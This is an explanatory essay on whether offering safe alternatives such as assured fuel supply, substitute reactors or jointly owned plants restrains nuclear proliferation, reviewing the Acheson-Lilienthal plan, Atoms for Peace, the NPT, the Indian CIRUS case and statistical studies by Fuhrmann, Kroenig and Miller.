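# Whether offering safe alternatives reduces dangerous technology development

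## What is offered, and how to tell whether it worked

A safe alternative is a product, service or technology that a supplier offers so that the recipient does not need to build a more dangerous one. For example, a nuclear fuel plant could also make material for bombs, so a government that fears a neighbour's plans to build one may offer to sell the neighbour fuel instead. Governments have made similar offers to countries that wanted rockets, to chemical firms and to weapons scientists, and the idea now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). Suppliers hope that a recipient whose civil needs are met will not develop the dangerous capability. The risk is diffusion, in which the offer itself gives knowledge, material or equipment to people who later use it for weapons. Nuclear power has the longest record of such offers, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

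### One industry for reactors and bombs

Most reactors run on uranium-235, a form of uranium that makes up less than one percent of the natural metal. Enrichment raises that share, usually to a few percent for reactor fuel and to about 90 percent for a bomb. The same kind of plant can produce both, and enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes much of the work needed to make bomb material.

Plutonium is another route to a weapon. In a running reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which stays in the used fuel among highly radioactive waste. Reprocessing extracts the plutonium chemically, after which it can be used in a reactor or a weapon.

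A reactor that burns bought fuel and sends the used fuel away worries outsiders much less than the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Nikitin, 2012), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that offers concentrate on those plants because governments commonly justify them by the need to secure fuel for their power stations, and a guarantee of fuel weakens that justification.

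Safeguards are the inspections and accounting meant to detect the diversion of civil nuclear material to weapons. According to the lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that no available procedure would prevent every diversion, and that inspectors would probably learn of a diversion only after it had happened.

### How the bargain arose

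In March 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, a committee that included Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, the public administrator David Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The members started from the fact that peaceful and military development are for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent". They rejected a ban on bombs policed by inspectors. A single enrichment plant of the diffusion type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to watch people as well as meters. Worse, rival countries that were each close to having a bomb would suspect one another, which would give them a reason to cheat.

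*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous atomic activities, which it listed as uranium mining, enrichment, making and separating plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could freely use radioactive tracers and small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, meaning fissile material with an additive that spoils it for bombs. A government that seized the fuel from one of these power reactors would need perhaps two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

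The committee acknowledged that safe reactors would depend on dangerous plants for their fuel, with about one kilowatt generated in dangerous reactors for every kilowatt in safe ones. It also said that the line between safe and dangerous would shift as the science developed. The public still overestimated how much safety denaturing could provide, and within weeks the State Department (1946) released a technical statement to correct the misunderstanding.

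The Soviet Union refused a modified version of the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The next American offer was less strict. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material to a bank run by a new international agency. The agency would allot the material to medicine, agriculture and above all electricity in "power-starved areas". Eisenhower conceded that knowledge of the bomb would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. But Cleary (2012) points out in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that the speech did not mention the danger of fuel-making plants, which had been central to the 1946 plan.

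The omission makes more sense given Eisenhower's priorities. According to *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program*, he mainly wanted to reduce Soviet stocks of fissile material so that Moscow could not build the hundreds of bombs needed for a knockout blow against American cities. He was less concerned about weapons spreading to new countries. In 1954, Soviet diplomats asked how sharing reactors, which make plutonium, would limit the number of countries with bombs. At a conference in Geneva the next year, French delegates shared what they knew about extracting plutonium from used fuel. American negotiators then tried to make recipients of power reactors hand over their used fuel to the new agency, but gave way after India, the Soviet Union and others objected.

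The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded on 29 July 1957, when the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) took effect. Since then, its task has been both to promote atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose.

The bargain took its lasting form in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons pledge not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Under Article IV they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear-armed parties also agree to negotiate disarmament. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have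 jeopardised its supreme interests.

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have argued about it for decades. Cleary writes that the United States has traditionally neither denied nor acknowledged a right to make fuel. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) is firmer, stating that a country that keeps its other pledges faces no legal barrier to a complete fuel industry of its own. A country offered fuel in exchange for giving up enrichment and reprocessing plants may therefore believe it is being asked to waive a right it already has.

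The argument continues. In July 2026 the United States announced a civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could lead to uranium enrichment in the kingdom, as de Guzman (2026) reported in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*. The agreement should take effect this December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). In May, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Iran was a major reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

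### Four kinds of offer

A **substitute product** serves the same civilian purpose with less danger. The denatured-fuel reactor of 1946 was a proposed substitute. *Civilian Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Bunn, 2001) describes one that was actually offered. In the 1950s, Sweden was developing heavy-water reactors that would give it both electricity and plutonium for weapons. The work ran late, the United States offered light-water reactors and fuel under safeguards, and Swedish industry stopped supporting the domestic design.

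An **assured supply** is a promise that the recipient will keep receiving what it needs, such as reactor fuel. For enrichment, the IAEA's expert group distinguished guarantees by suppliers, by a consortium of governments, and with IAEA backing. The main attraction of an assured supply is that it transfers no know-how, but somebody has to pay for idle reserve capacity. Nikitin lists eight fuel-supply proposals from 2003 to 2007 and says most were variations on ideas at least 30 years old.

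In a **jointly owned facility**, several countries share the dangerous plant. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands own the enrichment company Urenco together. Eurodif, a French-based venture, enriched uranium only in France and delivered it to the foreign partners who had helped pay for the plant. The expert group counted both as successes. Eurodif's design kept the technology in France, but Pakistan made its bomb material with centrifuge technology stolen from a Urenco contractor, Bunn records. A country may also refuse a shared plant, as Iran did in the 1970s when American diplomats pressed the Shah's negotiators to accept a multinational reprocessing plant. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger backed the concept in public but called it a "fraud" in private, Cleary reports, and doubted that a foreign partner would even protest if the host country expelled that partner.

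**Hosted use** means that the recipient uses something that the supplier still owns or keeps on its own premises. In a nuclear fuel lease, the supplier owns the fuel throughout and takes it back after use, including the plutonium in it. The main difficulty is finding a country whose voters will accept nuclear waste from abroad. The AI equivalent is access to a model or chips that the supplier hosts and can cut off.

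### The recipient's choice

Whether an offer works depends on how it looks to the recipient. A simple rule captures the main considerations. A government or firm builds its own programme if

b + d − c > p × s

Here b is the civil value to the recipient of having its own programme, d is the value it puts on the dangerous capability, and c is the cost of building. The value of the offer while supply lasts is s, and p is the recipient's estimate of the chance that supply will last. Electricity, industrial spin-offs and national pride count towards b, and fear of a nuclear-armed neighbour counts towards d.

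The numbers below are invented. In every row, b = 10 and s = 10. The values d = 4 and c = 9 also apply unless the row lists a different value.

| Invented case | Worth of building | Worth of the offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient trusts the supplier (p = 0.9) | 10 + 4 − 9 = 5 | 9 | Accepts |
| Recipient doubts the supplier (p = 0.4) | 5 | 4 | Builds |
| Trusted supplier, but the offer teaches skills that cut c by 5 | 10 + 4 − 4 = 10 | 9 | Builds |
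| The same, with an expected penalty of 3 for building | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 | Accepts |
| Strong wish for the weapon (d = 12), no skills taught, no penalty | 10 + 12 − 9 = 13 | 10 at most | Builds |

The offer is the same in the top two rows. Only the recipient's trust changes, and the decision flips when p falls below 0.5.

People who hold that **offers spread capability** are thinking of the row on skills, and their standard example is India. According to Bunn, Canada supplied the research reactor that made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor, and the reprocessing method came from American technology declassified under Atoms for Peace. Help can also raise d. Bunn quotes the political scientist James Walsh, who suspected that the worst effect of Atoms for Peace was the spread of "little Atomic Energy Commissions", many of which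 later lobbied for the bomb.

Others hold that **offers restrain** recipients. They think the typical recipient trusts its supplier or fears the penalty enough to comply, and that dependence gives the supplier leverage, since it can hurt the recipient by cutting it off. Sweden partly fits this view. The American offer removed the civil reason for a plutonium-making reactor, but Bunn attributes the end of the weapons programme to a lack of political support at home.

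That qualification leads to the view that **offers matter little**. If d is large enough, as in the bottom row, no offer of this size can succeed. If c is large enough, no offer is necessary. At c = 15, building is worth −1, so the actor stays out regardless of the offer. Bunn judged that security, politics and bureaucracy affect these decisions more than access to technology does. Cleary came to a similar conclusion from American dealings with Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, where the country's wider relationship with Washington tended to matter most. Statistical studies of many countries have not settled which of the three camps is right.

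The rule simplifies by treating accepting and building as alternatives, when a recipient may do both. Taiwan and Yugoslavia each took civil nuclear help and used it as cover for secret weapons programmes. Such a recipient gets the benefits of both until someone catches it, so the penalty and the safeguards that make it credible matter a great deal.

### What counts as success

An offer can succeed in three senses: the recipient never pursues the weapon, never acquires it, or ends up with less latent ability to make one quickly. These measures often give different results. Taiwan started a weapons programme, gave it up under American pressure in the 1970s, then restarted it and gave it up again in the 1980s. Its civil supply arrangements failed to prevent pursuit, although Taiwan never acquired a weapon. Several other countries hold large amounts of fissile material and advanced nuclear technology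 but have chosen not to build weapons. They count as successes on acquisition but do badly on latent ability, which matters because members can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

Whichever measure is used, the outcome has to be compared with what would have happened without the offer. Under the rule, an actor with no offer builds whenever b + d − c is above zero. The actor in the row on skills would therefore have built anyway, since building was worth 5 to it before the training. The offer lowered c but did not cause the programme. An offer causes a programme only if the actor would otherwise have stayed out, as the actor with c = 15 would have. If training cuts its c to 10, building is worth 4, and if it sees only a 0.3 chance that supply will last, the offer is worth 3. The actor then builds because of the offer.

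The opposite mistake is to credit an offer with restraint that would have happened anyway. Nikitin notes that attempts in the 1970s to limit fuel-making plants by agreement failed, but high costs and a slump in the nuclear market still deterred many countries. If one of that decade's supply schemes had gone ahead, people would probably have credited it for the restraint.

Without the offer, a country may still get help elsewhere. American officials negotiating with the Shah worried that strict terms would send Iran to less scrupulous suppliers, and its dealings with France and West Germany seemed to support this worry. The IAEA's expert group compared each of its options with a national plant under safeguards. That comparison is fair for a country already set on having a plant, but it overstates the offer's benefit if the country would not otherwise have had one.

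A simple comparison of countries that received civil nuclear help with countries that did not mixes the effect of the help with the reasons some countries received it. A government that wants a bomb has reason to seek civil technology as a cover, which makes help look more harmful than it is. Suppliers also favour allies, some of which feel safe enough under a patron's protection to do without a bomb, and this makes help look more benign than it is.

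## The case that peaceful help spreads dangerous capability

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, made the most direct argument that civil nuclear offers backfire. Fuhrmann argued that countries that receive peaceful help become more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also face a security threat. Fuhrmann rejected the usual division between dangerous fuel-making plants and safer kinds of help, arguing that no kind of nuclear help is "proliferation-proof" and that training scientists and supplying research or power reactors also make the spread of weapons more likely.

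On this argument, peaceful help can spread dangerous capability even when the recipient has no bad intentions. A government may accept a reactor purely for research or electricity. If a neighbour tests a bomb ten years later, the country already has a reactor, a stock of used fuel and several hundred people who know how to handle it. It could then build a weapon in a few years on a tolerable budget, which it could not have done before. Under the rule b + d − c > p × s, the help lowered c, the cost of building, long before d, the value of the dangerous capability, rose. If this is right, suppliers cannot make their offers safe by turning away governments with bad intentions, because the intention may form after delivery.

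### From civil programme to weapons programme

Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, cites the IAEA's working assumption that 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for a basic device. A civil reactor can make that much plutonium, although the used fuel still needs reprocessing. Fuhrmann later wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that Iraq probably intended to use Osiraq, a civil facility that France supplied and Israel bombed in 1981, for military purposes.

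Iraq's next decade shows that hands-on skill matters as much as equipment. Between 1981 and 1991, its engineers tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers, all without success, before settling on electromagnetic separation. Iraq spent billions of dollars and never got a bomb. Centrifuges, for example, enrich uranium by spinning it at around the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep the cylinders from crashing. Pakistan had an easier time. China provided it with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, and Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working.

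Ordinary civil training is further from bomb-making than this. Still, someone who learns abroad to run a research reactor or handle radioactive chemicals can use the same skills at home to work with plutonium, and inspectors cannot track skills as they track fuel. Scholars disagree about how much such skills help a country build a bomb. Kroenig cites Alexander Montgomery's argument that countries without long experience of weapons production still struggle after receiving help.

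A civil programme also gives a country's engineers and buyers a respectable reason to visit foreign plants and learn which firms make which parts. Bunn lists precision explosives, flash X-ray cameras and high-speed switches among the items that would-be nuclear powers acquired from non-nuclear civilian industries. Even if nuclear suppliers stopped all exports, they could therefore block only some of what a weapons programme needs.

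Recipients may later become suppliers. The Soviet Union gave China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960. China tested a bomb in 1964, and from 1981 to 1986 it passed highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design to Pakistan. Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Moscow had no say in the later transfers. These were not peaceful offers, but civil help can lead to the same loss of control, since a recipient that has mastered a technology can teach it to others without the original supplier's consent.

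Finally, help can strengthen the atomic lobbies that worried Walsh. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Kroenig summarises, gives three main reasons why states seek nuclear weapons: security, prestige, and pressure from domestic lobbies, mainly the national nuclear establishment. A supplier that trains scientists and equips an atomic energy commission provides that lobby with members, a budget and access to ministers.

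### Canada's reactor and India's test

Canada offered India a research reactor in 1955, and the two governments signed an agreement the next year. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, so India did not need enriched fuel, and it used heavy water from the United States. Reactors of this type are useful for research and for making medical isotopes, but they are also good at making plutonium suitable for weapons. India promised to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement, signed before the IAEA existed, did not provide for inspections.

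India then built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, which began separating plutonium from the reactor's used fuel in the mid-1960s. Meanwhile, American institutions were training many Indian nuclear scientists.

The threat to India grew after the help began. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission, argued in a radio broadcast that month that nuclear explosives were cheap, and he soon got the prime minister's approval for research on a "peaceful" one. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

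This is the best single case for Fuhrmann's argument, because it includes nearly every route and the events happened in the order his argument requires. But parts of it are weaker than they look. India set up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1948, years before Canada's offer, so foreign help strengthened the lobby but did not create it. India also went on to build a larger plutonium-producing reactor, Dhruva, largely by itself, so it could probably have made plutonium without Canada, though later. However, the engineers who designed Dhruva had learned a good deal from CIRUS.

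The terms of the deal also matter. Canada supplied India with CIRUS, a reactor well suited to making plutonium, left the used fuel there and relied on a promise of peaceful use. The light-water reactors that the United States offered Sweden came with safeguards, and a fuel lease would have taken the plutonium out of the country. CIRUS is strong evidence against offers on Canada's terms, but weaker evidence against offers that deal with the used fuel.

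A country does not need a civil programme to build a bomb. Bunn points out that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain developed their weapons in dedicated military programmes before civil nuclear energy existed. The diffusion argument is about countries that came later, which could build a bomb faster with a civil programme.

### Two thousand agreements

To test whether India was typical, Fuhrmann assembled data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. In his statistical analysis, countries that received peaceful help were more likely to begin weapons programmes and more likely to build a bomb. Both links were stronger for countries that also faced security threats.

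The rule for the recipient's choice helps explain why threats would matter so much. As an invented example, suppose two countries each value a civil programme at 10 and the supplier's offer at 9, and training cuts the cost of building from 12 to 8.

| Invented country | Worth of building before training | Worth of building after training | Worth of the offer | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
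| Few enemies (d = 1) | 10 + 1 − 12 = −1 | 10 + 1 − 8 = 3 | 9 | None: it still accepts |
| Hostile neighbour (d = 8) | 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 | 10 + 8 − 8 = 10 | 9 | It now builds |

Both countries receive identical training, but the training changes the decision only in the one that a threat has already brought close to building. Most recipients are not in that position, so a supplier that looks at the average recipient may conclude that its help is harmless.

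In his later book, which covers 1945 to 2000, Fuhrmann finds that countries that accumulated nuclear help were much more likely to want and to build weapons, particularly if they went through an international crisis after the help arrived. India between 1956 and 1964 fits this pattern closely.

The data have limits as evidence about safe alternatives. An agreement is a promise to cooperate, and one may lead to a power station while another leads to a few exchange visits. A count of agreements also combines very different kinds of help, so the overall result cannot show whether a guarantee of reactor fuel by itself raises or lowers the risk. There are thousands of agreements, but by Kroenig's count only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000. Any statistical finding about acquisition, as opposed to starting a programme, therefore depends on the histories of a handful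 of countries.

### Help with the dangerous parts

Kroenig looked more narrowly at what happens when a country receives help with the most dangerous parts of the technology. He called this sensitive nuclear assistance and defined it as helping to design or build weapons, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping with enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material. His definition excludes help with reactors, fuel services, scientific exchanges and uranium mining.

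Kroenig included a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it. Twelve countries qualified as recipients between 1945 and 2000: Algeria, Brazil, China, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Japan, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Taiwan. Their suppliers were the Soviet Union, France, Italy, Germany, China and Pakistan.

The analysis estimates a country's hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons, which is roughly its chance of acquiring them in a given year if it has not already done so. Kroenig compared the hazard for recipients with the hazard for other countries, first without adjustment and then adjusting for wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

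| Comparison | Countries | Hazard for recipients, as a multiple of the hazard for others | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 156 | 28 | 4.3 to 180 |
| Adjusted for other differences | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Adjusted, only countries with a weapons programme | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Recipients matched with similar non-recipients | 48 | 13 | 1.7 to 96 |

Kroenig's headline result, that sensitive help raises the risk by more than 700 percent, comes from the adjusted figure of 8.1. But the starting risk is low. If a country has one chance in a thousand of acquiring a bomb each year, multiplying that by 8.1 raises its chance over twenty years from about 2 percent to about 15 percent. Countries above Kroenig's threshold of industrial capacity had roughly thirty times the risk of countries below it, so a steel industry and a large electricity supply predicted acquisition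 better than foreign help did.

The ranges are wide because the result depends on few countries. Of the nine that acquired weapons, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help by Kroenig's definition. The finding remains statistically significant if any one of the three is left out, but Kroenig acknowledges in a note that it does not if any two are. Among the other nine recipients, North Korea tested a device in 2006, after the period of the study, and eight had no weapon when Kroenig wrote.

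The measure is also blunt because it records only whether a country received sensitive help, not how much. In his historical discussion, Kroenig argues that Egypt has no bomb because it failed for decades to find a supplier. But the data count Egypt as a recipient because France helped it with reprocessing in 1980. Israel received far more help. France built it a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel went from a small research reactor in 1958 to an assembled weapon in 1967.

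French help to Israel was not an attempt to keep Israel from building a bomb. Kroenig's result is therefore a reason to leave enrichment and reprocessing technology out of an offer, as an assured fuel supply does, but it gives little reason to withhold fuel. It also does not show that all help outside Kroenig's definition of "sensitive" is safe. India is one of the six countries in the data that acquired weapons without sensitive help, because a research reactor does not count as sensitive. A supplier that refused only sensitive help would therefore still have supplied India's CIRUS research reactor.

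### Help from the IAEA

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme gives its members equipment, training and fellowships. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied help given from 1972 onwards. They found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. The finding is awkward for the treaty bargain because the IAEA is also the agency that checks whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons.

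Pakistan shows how a modest project can matter. In the 1970s the IAEA supported uranium exploration in Pakistan's Dera Ghazi Khan district. Exploration is among the nuclear activities furthest from building a bomb. However, Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so safeguards applied only to particular plants and imports. Foreign suppliers could attach conditions to the uranium they sold, but Pakistan could use ore from its own mines as it wished, including as raw material for the enrichment plant that produced uranium for its bombs.

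The agency's contribution was small compared with the stolen centrifuge technology and the help from China. Pakistan might have found the ore without help, since the deposits were on its own territory. The exploration work probably saved time and money on an early step, but it did not solve the problems that Iraq had failed to overcome.

A donor that wants to stop such projects has to know what they involve. The United States pays about a quarter of the programme's budget, and its Department of Energy and national laboratories review proposed projects for proliferation risk. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the reviewers had only the title for 1,519 of the 1,565 proposals they considered from 1998 through 2006, or 97 percent (GAO 2009).

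The figure of 1,565 covers all the proposals under review, most of which were probably harmless. According to GAO's 2011 testimony *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the vast majority of the programme's projects have not involved sensitive materials or technology. But reviewers who see only titles cannot identify the projects that do involve them.

The programme was no stricter about who received help. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* also records that neither the State Department nor the IAEA systematically limited help to India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the treaty, or to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then listed as state sponsors of terrorism. A former head of the programme told the auditors that staff evaluated requests strictly on technical merit. The programme therefore lacked two obvious precautions, checking the project and checking the recipient, although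 this does not prove that the projects contributed to weapons.

### Did the help come first, or the wish for a bomb?

Reverse causation is a problem for all three statistical studies. A government may seek civil help because it wants a bomb, as in Taiwan and Yugoslavia, so a link between help and weapons programmes need not mean that the help caused the programmes.

An invented example shows how such a link can mislead. Suppose that 20 countries out of 100 want a bomb, that half of those 20 will start a programme, and that help has no effect on which countries do. Countries that want a bomb are keener to get help, so 16 of the 20 receive it, compared with 24 of the other 80.

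| Invented group | Countries | Countries that want a bomb | Weapons programmes | Share with a programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received help | 40 | 16 | 8 | 20 percent |
| Received no help | 60 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 percent |

Countries that receive help are six times as likely to have a weapons programme as countries that don't, although the help had no effect. The difference disappears when we compare only countries that want a bomb. Half of those start a programme whether they receive help (8 of 16) or not (2 of 4).

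Kroenig made such a comparison among only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. All of them presumably wanted a bomb, or at least the option of one, yet those that received sensitive help had 4.4 times the hazard of acquiring one compared with those that didn't. This is the best evidence in any of the studies that help itself made a difference. But the estimate is about half as large as the one for all countries, and its range only just excludes no effect.

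As another precaution, Kroenig matched recipients with similar non-recipients. Before matching, 75 percent of recipient observations came from countries above the industrial threshold, compared with 23 percent for non-recipients, and 76 percent came from countries with a lasting military rival, compared with 27 percent. Matching almost removed both gaps, but it could not remove a difference in how badly governments wanted the bomb, because nobody has measured that directly.

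Suppliers' choice of recipients adds to the difficulty. In related research, Kroenig found that states are more likely to give sensitive help to countries with which they share an enemy. Such countries have strong reasons to want a weapon and may pursue it harder than other countries with programmes. Suppliers may also prefer well-organised partners, which would matter if bad management ruins many weapons programmes, as the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues. In either case, some of the apparent effect of help would be due to the recipient's own determination or competence.

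Fuhrmann's finding that help is most dangerous when a crisis follows it is some evidence against reverse causation, because it suggests that at least some recipients probably decided to seek a bomb after the help arrived. India accepted a reactor in 1956, so it could not have been responding to China's 1964 bomb, which may explain why India wanted its own. Reverse causation is still possible, since governments in dangerous regions can anticipate crises, and some may accept civil technology partly as insurance.

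Brown and Kaplow's separation of fuel-cycle help from other kinds also helps test whether the link merely reflects which countries receive help. If only rich or well-connected countries received IAEA help, and such countries were also more likely to seek weapons, then help with medicine or farming should predict weapons programmes about as well as fuel-cycle help does. A link specific to the fuel cycle makes that explanation less likely. It does not rule out reverse causation, because a government seeking cover for a weapons programme would ask for fuel-cycle help in particular.

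### The dispute over reactors

Fuhrmann's broadest claim, that even reactors and training spread the bomb, soon met resistance. Bluth, Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to his article in the journal that had published it, and their exchange with Fuhrmann appeared as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

Kroenig's data already contained a result that was hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's. As a check, Kroenig had added a variable for whether a country had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor. Countries that had received this help were *less* likely to acquire nuclear weapons in every model that included the variable, and the difference was statistically significant in some. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) later took a similar position on energy programmes more generally.

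The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig and Fuhrmann measured different things. Kroenig asked only whether a country had ever received help with a reactor, while Fuhrmann looked at many kinds of agreements, which a country can accumulate over decades. Kroenig checked whether countries acquired weapons, while Fuhrmann also studied whether they started weapons programmes. Help could tempt more governments to start a programme even if most of them later gave up.

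How each study treats sensitive help may also matter. Kroenig estimated the effect of reactors while holding sensitive help constant, which is the right method if the two kinds of help are separate. But if reactor deals often lead to reprocessing deals, this method leaves out part of the harm that reactors do. Fuhrmann's count of agreements has the opposite weakness. If the countries with many ordinary agreements were also the ones that received reprocessing plants, the count will attribute some of the harm done by the plants to reactors and training.

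Suppliers' preference for allies could also make reactor help look harmless. Kroenig allowed for alliances with nuclear-armed states, which removes some of this bias, but suppliers know more about their customers than a researcher can measure. Kroenig also suggested that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working, with countries willing to give up the chance to develop nuclear weapons in return for help with basic research and energy.

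## The case that dependence on safe supply holds states back

Kroenig found that countries with foreign-built reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb. Miller's explanation is that a power programme makes a secret weapons effort easier for outsiders to detect and gives the country more to lose if suppliers cut it off. He accepts that the programme also trains nuclear engineers and produces plutonium, which makes a bomb technically easier to build. He concludes that these effects roughly cancel out, so nuclear power has done little to spread nuclear weapons.

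That conclusion, if correct, means that nuclear power programmes do not spread nuclear weapons, but it does not show that they prevent their spread. The stronger claim is that suppliers can use a country's dependence on them to stop its weapons programme, and the evidence for this comes mainly from South Korea and Taiwan.

### Easier to detect

A government can hardly hide a nuclear power programme. It has to buy equipment from foreign firms for years, which gives intelligence agencies many chances to watch or infiltrate the work. Reactors and research centres are easy to observe, and most suppliers insist on inspections. Asking for an enrichment or reprocessing plant makes outsiders even more suspicious, because such a plant rarely makes economic sense for a country with few reactors.

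Miller tested this idea on 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had collected the assessments and judged whether each one underestimated the country's progress, overestimated it or got it about right. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Miller reports.

| American assessment of progress | Country had a power programme | Country had none |
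|---|---|---|
| Too low | 4 | 17 |
| About right | 10 | 11 |
| Too high | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 33 |

Analysts were more suspicious of countries with power programmes but hardly more accurate about them (37 percent right, against 33 percent for countries without them). That suspicion helps a supplier who fears missing a weapons programme, but it also means more false alarms. The evidence is limited because the government chose which assessments to declassify, and many of the 60 concern the same few countries.

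Suspicion did lead to pressure. Countries with a power programme faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years they were pursuing a weapon, compared with 8.9 percent for those without a power programme. The gap remains after adjusting for whether the country was an American ally or adversary, and for the tougher laws Congress passed in the late 1970s.

Countries without nuclear power programmes often had more time to work towards a bomb before others recognised what they were doing. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought the country could build a bomb by the 1990s only if it received a foreign reactor fairly soon. Iraq was turning to enrichment instead, largely unnoticed. North Korea had been building a reactor for two years before American intelligence spotted it in 1982, and Washington was not convinced until 1989 that the aim was a weapon. By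 1992, IAEA inspectors thought the country had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

### More to lose

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which need enriched fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Eleven of those 12, and all five of the main countries that sold reactors, belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. Since 1978 the United States has required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they built themselves, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992.

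Under the rule b + d − c > p × s, dependence raises s, the value of the offer while supply lasts. In an invented example, a weapons-capable programme is worth 13 to a government. With one small reactor, the country values bought fuel at 10, so the government builds the programme. If reactors later provide half the country's electricity, the fuel may be worth 20. The government then keeps to the bargain as long as it thinks the chance of continued supply is above 0.65.

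Dependence on safe supply restrains a country only if its government cannot have both the fuel and the weapon, which requires outsiders who can see what it is doing and are willing to act.

### Fifteen decisions to seek the bomb

Between 1945 and 2009, 28 states had a power reactor running or under construction and never pursued nuclear weapons. Miller uses data from the political scientist Christopher Way, who counts a state as pursuing weapons once it takes a serious step, such as a cabinet decision or work on the weapon itself.

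The number 28 makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is. Seven of these states, such as Lithuania and Slovakia, inherited their reactors when a larger country broke up. Another four, such as Austria and Cuba, never got a reactor running. That leaves 17 that built power reactors and used them. Sweden, Switzerland, Romania and Yugoslavia also seriously considered a weapon. Way counts this as exploring the option, a step short of pursuit.

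Seventeen countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid. Ten of them had a nuclear power programme while pursuing weapons, but only five had started the power programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of those five, only Argentina had a power reactor running before it pursued weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan started their weapons programmes first, so power reactors cannot explain those decisions.

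Miller compared risks using country-years from 1954 to 2000, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. He checked whether a country with a power programme in one year began to pursue a weapon in the next. The number of starts in the table is calculated from his rates.

| Situation | Country-years | Starts of pursuit | Yearly chance of a start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17 percent |
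| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25 percent |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51 percent |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20 percent |

Power programmes appear to slightly reduce the risk in the top two rows and to more than double it in the bottom two. Both comparisons rest on the same 15 starts. The difference in the top pair could easily be chance (p = 0.70). For the bottom pair p is 0.10, so a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten even if power programmes made no difference.

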